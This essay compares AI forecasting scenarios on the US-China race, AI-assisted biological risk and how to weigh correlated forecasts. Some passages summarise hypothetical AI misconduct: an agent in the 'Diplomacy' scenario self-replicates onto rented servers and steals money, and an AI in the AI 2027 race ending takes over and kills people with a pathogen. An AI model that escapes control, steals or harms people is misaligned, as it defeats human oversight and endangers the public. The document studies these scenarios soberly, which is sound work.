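Aschenbrenner expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, the president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but decides against it on the advice of technology executives. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Officials later draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centers for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

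In "Big AI", another of the European scenarios, government and industry are also close, but the companies have more power. Three American companies control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, they threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU backs down. Beijing invests heavily but stops short of an arms race, because AI agents are valuable to the economy but not decisive in war.

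Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team both say that a longer lead gives a country more time for safety work. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its AI is under control and still be well ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall behind if it did the same. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should build the longest lead it can.

An American push to win the AI race works only if China doesn't speed up in response. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that such a push could provoke the race it is meant to win. The United States might lose, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so each side could misjudge how far ahead the other is.

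Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition generally erodes safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that the effect depends on the industry and its regulators, and that self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to fail. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the case that worries Aschenbrenner most.

### Win, slow down or make a deal

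Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government worried enough to sign one would also understand that a lag of months could become permanent, and so would be tempted to break it. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the democracies win first and then use their lead to impose safety rules, much as the United States helped build the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Even the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on an American lead, which lets the United States pause. The government pools the computing power of the leading American projects, and outside researchers help OpenBrain build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. Only then does the United States bargain with China, whose own superintelligence is weaker.

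*AI 2040* differs from both. It has the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing ones through customer records and power use, and move them to data centers that inspectors from both countries audit. Alexander reports the team's estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with them. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. The two countries would then together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pausing for several years when it reached roughly the level of the most brilliant humans.

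The idea of a verified deal is older than *AI 2040*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China limits the size of training runs and tracks chips.

Alexander argues plausibly that China has reason to accept the deal, since it is losing and an enforced tie would be an improvement. But the same reasoning makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, because the United States would be giving up a lead. The *AI 2040* team handles this by assuming that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a test of a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. According to Friedman, the team's members give the plan only a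 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and estimate a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years.

Counting chips also helps little if someone learns to train dangerous AI on very few of them. A reader raised this objection under the AI Futures Project's announcement and proposed restricting who can learn about advanced AI research, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another reader answered that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could secretly use it. The plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but Alexander concedes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal between distrustful countries can hold.

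In "The Plateau", the slowest European scenario, AI improves so little that by 2027 defense analysts no longer expect it to decide wars. Talk of an arms race fades without the need for a treaty. The geopolitical claims therefore depend heavily on the claims about takeoff.

### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that when a technology is useful almost everywhere, as electricity and computing are, the country that spreads it most widely through its economy gains more than the one that invents it first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, in Ding's view because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who brought new machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer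 electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms then put computers to use more widely than Japanese firms did.

On this account, how well hospitals, factories and government offices can use AI matters much more than a few months' lead in the best model, and learning to use it well takes training and time. Narayanan and Kapoor base their slow forecast on the same observation about adoption. The policy advice is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's, because a secret national project would keep the best AI away from most of the people who could find uses for it.

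Ding's cases come from slow contests between economies. Aschenbrenner worries about a fast military contest and uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model. In that war, a coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could produce a similar technological lead within a few years, and perhaps the means to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

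The example supports Ding as much as Aschenbrenner. Besides inventing guided bombs and better tank sights, the coalition had bought them in quantity and trained crews to use them, and the military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the crews' skill was essential to the result. Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories would speed up production too, and that superhuman hacking might disable an opponent without requiring any factories. Hacking is probably the best candidate for a military advantage that needs little adoption. The case is weaker for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against superintelligence.

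### Views from outside the United States

Özcan and colleagues in Europe consider dependence as much of a danger as losing a race. In "Arms Race", Europe relies on American AI and on American help for Ukraine, and the United States cuts off Europe's exports of chipmaking equipment to China without warning. In one ending, European auditors who monitor a truce between the United States and China gain enough influence to make Europe a third power. In "Diplomacy", cooperation begins after an accident in which an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The public outcry helps push the United States and China toward limits on releasing powerful models, but neither government agrees to stop developing them in secret.

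None of these outlooks has a Chinese author, although their plots depend on what Chinese leaders decide. In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits to the race in mid-2026 and starts nationalizing AI research. Rendall and colleagues, who work at British and German universities, concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

China's published policy seems closer to the contest Ding describes. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Özcan and colleagues make a similar judgment in "Take-off", in which the Communist Party sees industrial dominance, rather than raw AI capability, as the path to global influence.

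Chinese views vary, however. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was its goal and that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. His account supports the American claim about computing power. In March 2024, several leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to call for a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Public plans and statements may leave out what the government is doing in secret. A model built for factories can also be useful to an army.

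### The record of 2026

The clearest test of these claims in 2026 concerned chips. Chinese companies had been avoiding American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If so, computing power largely sets the pace of Chinese AI, as Kokotajlo's team assumed. Aschenbrenner's idea that China could soon make up for such a loss at home looks weaker, at least for now.

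Theft is harder to judge, because a successful theft might stay secret. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This is less dramatic than the theft in *AI 2027*, since distillation can transfer some of the better model's abilities but not the model itself.

The United States and China were also talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under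 human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

None of this settles whether Aschenbrenner was right about treaties. The talks went further than those in *AI 2027*, where American diplomats ignore China's overtures. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't limit how fast anyone trains new models, and neither government has publicly agreed to let the other inspect its data centers. The closest scenario is "Diplomacy", in which the presidents set up a hotline and make a limited deal while both countries keep developing AI. In that scenario, this happens only in 2029, after a public scare.

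### How a forecast can help cause a race

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself come true. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975, he changed the pace to every two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry wrote shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. A new chipmaking machine takes years to develop and is useless if the matching materials and designs aren't ready. The roadmaps gave everyone the same dates, and any company that missed one risked losing its customers.

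For decades, chips improved at about the pace Moore had predicted, partly because thousands of engineers were working to that schedule. The prediction's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that Moore had insight into technology. Progress still slowed in the 2010s because of physical limits.

A race forecast can work in a similar way, through fear. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would each prefer mutual restraint, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, racing against a racing rival at 2, and restraint against a racing rival at 0. A government that sees a 75 percent chance of restraint by the other should hold back, since holding back is worth 3 on average and racing 2.75. If a persuasive forecast lowers that estimate to 60 percent, holding back is worth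 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it should race. The other government sees this and races too, so the forecast comes true even though both governments would have preferred mutual restraint.

Aschenbrenner would reject the first assumption. If both governments value winning more than mutual restraint, each will race regardless of what it expects the other to do, and no forecast can make much difference. People who disagree about whether race forecasts are dangerous may really be disagreeing about what the two governments want.

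Forecasts can also influence investment. If a company persuades investors that AGI is near, they pay for more chips, which make its models better. Forecasters who extrapolate from computing power then see a steeper trend and may predict AGI sooner, which attracts more money. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the inputs with predictive value because investors risk their own money. But they also note that forecasts based on computing power increasingly shape investment. To the extent that investors act on those forecasts, their investment is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right. Forecasters may also have a financial stake in their predictions. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the thesis of *Situational Awareness* when it came out.

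In "The Plateau", disappointing products and a weak economy scare off investors, so companies can't afford larger training runs and progress slows further. A widely believed forecast of stagnation could also help to cause such a slowdown.

All this makes a race weaker evidence for the outlooks than it seems. Suppose the theory is that AI gives the leader such an advantage that governments are bound to race. Had the theory never been published, the chance of a race might have been 80 percent if it were right and 30 percent if it were wrong. Someone who started out 50 percent confident in the theory should then become 73 percent confident after seeing a race. Now suppose officials read the published theory, and this raises the two chances to 85 and 60 percent. The same race should leave that person only 59 percent confident.

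A forecast that few officials read avoids most of this problem. In an August 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo predicted sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips, more than a year before the government imposed them. The post was obscure at the time and is unlikely to have influenced the decision. Its success is therefore better evidence of Kokotajlo's judgment than a race that began after *AI 2027* became famous would be.

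It is unclear how much the famous outlooks have influenced governments, and much of the race talk came before them. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In January 2025, the *AGI Memo* from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, made a similar recommendation to policymakers. The same month, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that Wang and other executives had been making this case for years, and that it served their companies' interests. These events all came before *AI 2027*. *Situational Awareness* could more plausibly have influenced the two recommendations,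 since it appeared months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The best-known sign of influence is that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, as Rodriguez and Cox mention in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat about it in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer sounds like the president in the scenario. But Vance had already told a summit in Paris in February, two months before the scenario came out, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The interview therefore shows that he knew the scenario, and perhaps that it fitted what he already thought.

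No public evidence shows that Vance or any other official made a different decision because of *AI 2027*. Such evidence might be an official's account of a changed plan, or internal documents from before and after the official read the forecast. Even then, the forecast could have encouraged a race or discouraged one. *AI 2027* describes a race that ends in disaster, and some readers may want to avoid that race rather than win it. With *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's team is openly trying to bring about the future it describes. If the talks between Washington and Beijing produce a verified agreement, the race forecast will have been wrong, possibly because people believed it and acted to prevent the race.

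## Where outlooks agree and part on biological risks

The outlooks describe two kinds of biological attack: a terrorist or a government uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen, or an AI with goals of its own uses a pathogen to get rid of people. Readers often merge them because both can end in a pandemic, but they have little else in common. AI-assisted bioterrorism requires a person who wants to kill and a model with extensive knowledge of biology, and it could happen years before AGI. For an AI to carry out its own attack, it would have to be outside anyone's control and able to get laboratory work done. In October 2026 there was still no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

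### Who uses the weapon

*AI 2027* includes both dangers. In the story, OpenBrain's newest model in late 2025 already has enough knowledge of biology to help terrorists, and the company assures the government that the model will refuse. In July 2027, outside evaluators find that a later model would be extremely dangerous in terrorists' hands, but it stays on the company's servers and its safeguards hold, so no attack follows. Biological weapons kill nearly everyone only in the race ending, in mid-2030, after an AI called Consensus-1 has spent months covering the land with factories and solar panels. By then the AI has already won, so the pathogen plays no part in how it gains power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, so the weapon was probably a late choice. The plot would work nearly as well with a different one.

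Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects AI to scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AI is improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thinks this order is good for biosecurity, because governments may already have rules for dangerous AI by the time it can help make bioweapons. The scenario leaves open whether a weaker model might give an early terrorist a small boost.

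OpenAI's ratings of its own models fit this order so far. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, the company's top risk category, for hacking, and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Other authors write mostly about human attackers. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce new biological weapons cheap enough for terrorist groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about an earlier stage of AI. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he warns that AI could give expert knowledge to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions becomes easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for misuse in general, a model often lacks the information to determine what its help is for, so the main defenses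 have to be outside the model.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes AI risk seriously but disputes the ending of *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he called biological doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He argued that a world with such powerful technology would also have far better defenses, and that the story gives the new powers to only one side. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody ever works out how to make AI loyal to people, so the defenders have no powerful AI they can trust. Their disagreement is mostly about who controls the AI, so a test of how much virology a model knows can't settle it.

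### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed numerical forecasts of human-caused biological risk come from a 2025 study, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do by early 2026.

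The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent at the baseline and 14 percent at the higher rate. The institute described the superforecasters' results as similar.

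Specialists also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The DNA rule operates outside the AI model, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor that kind of defense. The estimate covers all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the DNA rule would achieve alone.

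Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a risk of about 1.5 percent for 2028. But the institute began planning another survey that August, and the median in that survey was again 0.3 percent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, or may have had a lower opinion of the test. In either case, what forecasters say about how much a future result would change their estimates is weak evidence of how much they will actually change them.

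Parry, Williams and colleagues report this later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its main purpose was to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which novices attempted three core tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. These are the groups' median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

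| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them, the gap could partly be chance. Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament by the same institute also generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did.

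Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The middle half of the estimates had run from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, and became much narrower. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the survey can't show how much of the convergence came from those and how much from the result.

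In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. That is much higher than the institute's 0.3 percent a year, but the researchers' category covered more than biology. It counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that did that much damage would qualify.

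### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The 2025 study used the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped develop. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, a skill people normally learn in the laboratory rather than from textbooks. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves. The novices had access to much of the knowledge they needed but couldn't get most of it out of the models.

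Scores have since stayed near the top of that range. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reports a score of about 61 percent for the model, three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The model did slightly better than its predecessor on one other biology test and worse on two. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. These scores leave out questions the models refused to answer, so they measure what a model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

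The trial that the forecasters tried to predict tested the same worry with real equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned who could use AI, and the companies' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

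Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a moderate effect. The raw numbers were consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI thought less of AI by the end than they had in the second week.

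The test and the trial suggest different conclusions, and each has an obvious weakness. The test presents a clearly described problem, whereas a beginner in a lab may not notice that anything is wrong. The trial used models from mid-2025, which current models far surpass. Even so, respondents to the second survey expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of AI users would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25 percent finished with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent.

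### How the companies rate their models

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than that the models would help. The precautions may be sensible, but they shouldn't count as a finding that the danger is real.

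Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

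Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. Anthropic had teams of experts work on difficult scientific problems with the model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had pointed out how much the previous rating depended on labor-intensive human trials.

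OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that fall, though employees kept finding problematic answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because it lacks data.

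### Skill, materials and motive

Skeptics have long said that a lack of information isn't what stops most attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the existing studies were few, often speculative and weak in method. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out that making a virus takes more than following written instructions. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, produce enough of the pathogen and spread it, all without being caught. Hong and colleagues spared the novices in the trial these obstacles by giving them a fully equipped laboratory, and about 95 percent still failed.

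The risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". People who want to kill at random are rare, and so are people with the skills to make a pathogen. To take invented figures, if one person in a million has the motive and one in ten thousand has the skill, and the two are unrelated, then fewer than one person in a world of eight billion would be expected to have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, about 80 people would have both. This example shows why Amodei can worry even though attacks have been so rare, and why the risk depends on whether AI really passes on the skill.

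Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate hands-on experience. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed without a teacher, but not how often, because there are few records of those who tried and gave up. Growing a virus also involves different difficulties from making an explosive.

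A better reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with a few years of laboratory training already has the manual skills and can recognize a bad answer. Amodei also warns that AI could let experts do more damage than before. The trial provides very little evidence about such people, and Anthropic's exercises with experts don't include laboratory work.

### How many kinds of evidence there are

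The belief that AI makes bioterrorism easier rests on written tests, one large laboratory trial, the companies' exercises with experts, and surveys of opinion. These are fewer kinds of evidence than the number of people who hold the belief would suggest, and the surveys depend heavily on the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute built its best-known forecasting result around the virology test, and the same test influenced the companies' decisions to add safeguards. Google used expert surveys in estimating harm. Treating the test, the forecast and the companies' precautions as three separate confirmations therefore counts some of the same evidence more than once.

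Some people worked on more than one of these studies. Seth Donoughe helped write the virology test and co-wrote the institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Luca Righetti worked on that study and on the laboratory trial. Another risk estimate, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, thanks Donoughe, three of the trial's authors and the institute, which helped run a survey for it. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. Even so, Hong and colleagues fixed the trial's main measure in advance, had the results judged blind, and published their finding that AI helped much less than most forecasters had expected.

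In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and senior executives from Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. Almost all the AI leaders Axios asked privately named an unstoppable pathogen as their greatest worry. They may know of unpublished results, which would make their agreement stronger evidence. But naming it as their greatest worry doesn't mean they think it's likely, and Axios called the scenario plausible rather than likely.

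## How much evidence agreement carries

Anyone who counts the same virology test three times will end up too confident about bioterrorism, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule is the standard method for changing a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is simplest with odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because the claim is true in one case for every four in which it is false. The rule is then

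new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance and then reads three outlooks that all predict one. Each outlook rests on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. How much the reader should raise that estimate depends on where the evidence came from.

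| Evidence behind the three outlooks | Calculation | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pieces | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| One report that all three authors used | 0.25 × 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The same report, plus private evidence with a ratio of 1.2 for each author | 0.25 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | 1.30 | 56% |

In every case the reader sees three authors predict a fast takeoff, but should find it very likely in one case and rather unlikely in another. When each author has a little private evidence, the first outlook raises the reader's probability of a fast takeoff from 20 to 47 percent, the second adds five points, and the third adds four.

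The 87 percent figure is valid only if the authors' findings are conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether a fast takeoff was coming would learn nothing more about one author's findings from hearing another's. Requiring unconditional independence would be too strict, because people who are usually right will often agree. As Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence*, two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't prove copying, and how often they agree when they are wrong is more informative.

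The 43 percent figure applies only if all three authors read the shared report correctly. Interpreting evidence about AI takes judgment, so a second author's reading can be useful even without new facts. Suppose the report would favor a fast takeoff 60 percent of the time if one were coming and 20 percent of the time if not, the same ratio of 3 as before, and that each author has a 20 percent chance of misreading which way it points. One outlook predicting a fast takeoff should then move the reader from 20 to 30 percent, a second to 38 and a third to 42. A thousand more could not move the reader past 43, because they can only confirm which way the report points, and the report may be wrong.

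In this example, every author predicts a fast takeoff, yet the reader should bet against it. Lahno (2014) proves in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that this can happen even when the experts are equally competent and judge separately, as long as they all rely on one source of evidence. Independent judgment protects against mistakes in reading the source, but not against mistakes in the source itself.

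### The effective number of forecasters

Many AI forecasts are dates rather than yes-or-no predictions, and there is a simple way to express how much evidence a group of them provides. Suppose that n forecasters each estimate the year in which AI will take over AI research, and that their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. Suppose also that every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they move together exactly.

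To find the variance of the group's average, add up the n separate variances and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρσ², and divide by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

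Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such forecasters is worth more than two independent ones. Half the variance of each forecaster's error comes from something they all share, such as a misleading benchmark, and averaging removes only the other half.

This approach comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. At a correlation of 0.5, the second forecaster adds a third of an independent forecaster, and the tenth adds less than a fiftieth.

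| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Three forecasters who have little in common provide more evidence than a hundred who share half their error. Someone who has read five outlooks from people who know one another would probably learn more from a competent forecaster outside the group than from a sixth member.

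Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. If nine forecasters copy one another exactly and a tenth works alone, a plain average gives the copied view nine-tenths of the weight, and the group is worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. Giving the tenth forecaster half the weight raises that to 2. Unequal accuracy causes a similar problem. If two forecasters are independent but one typically misses by twice as much as the other, their average is less accurate than the better forecaster alone. The formula measures only the value of a plain average, which is often not the best way to combine the forecasts.

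Researchers have measured ρ for some questions with known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three long-outdated language models from rival companies to forecast 568 questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in forecasting crowds. At those values, ten people would be worth between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters.

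The figure for the models probably overstates how alike they are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. An event nobody could have foreseen therefore gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any evidence. Nobody can calculate ρ this way for takeoff, because it hasn't happened.

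*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same worry. It described a suspicion that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten people or so. If that was right, hundreds of timelines provided at most as much evidence as ten independent ones. If the ten people's errors were also correlated at 0.5, the timelines provided less evidence than two independent ones. The post launched a survey to find out whom people deferred to.

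### How to combine forecasts that overlap

Suppose two forecasters both start at 20 percent, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves them to 43 percent. If they found different evidence, someone who knew all of it would multiply the odds by 9 and arrive at 69 percent. If they found the same evidence, that person would arrive at 43 percent. The forecasters' final numbers are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only those numbers can't be right in both.

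Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, worked out what else the method needs. Each forecaster gives two probabilities, one based only on what the whole group knows and one based on everything that forecaster knows. If they agree on the first, the combined odds are

combined odds = (product of everyone's final odds) ÷ (shared odds)ⁿ⁻¹

Each person's final odds already include the shared information, so multiplying the odds of n people counts it n times. The formula therefore divides out the n − 1 extra copies. For the two forecasters with separate evidence, the calculation is 0.75 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 2.25, or 69 percent. For the three authors who shared a report and had a little evidence of their own, the report alone justified 43 percent, each author ended at 47 percent, and the formula gives 56 percent.

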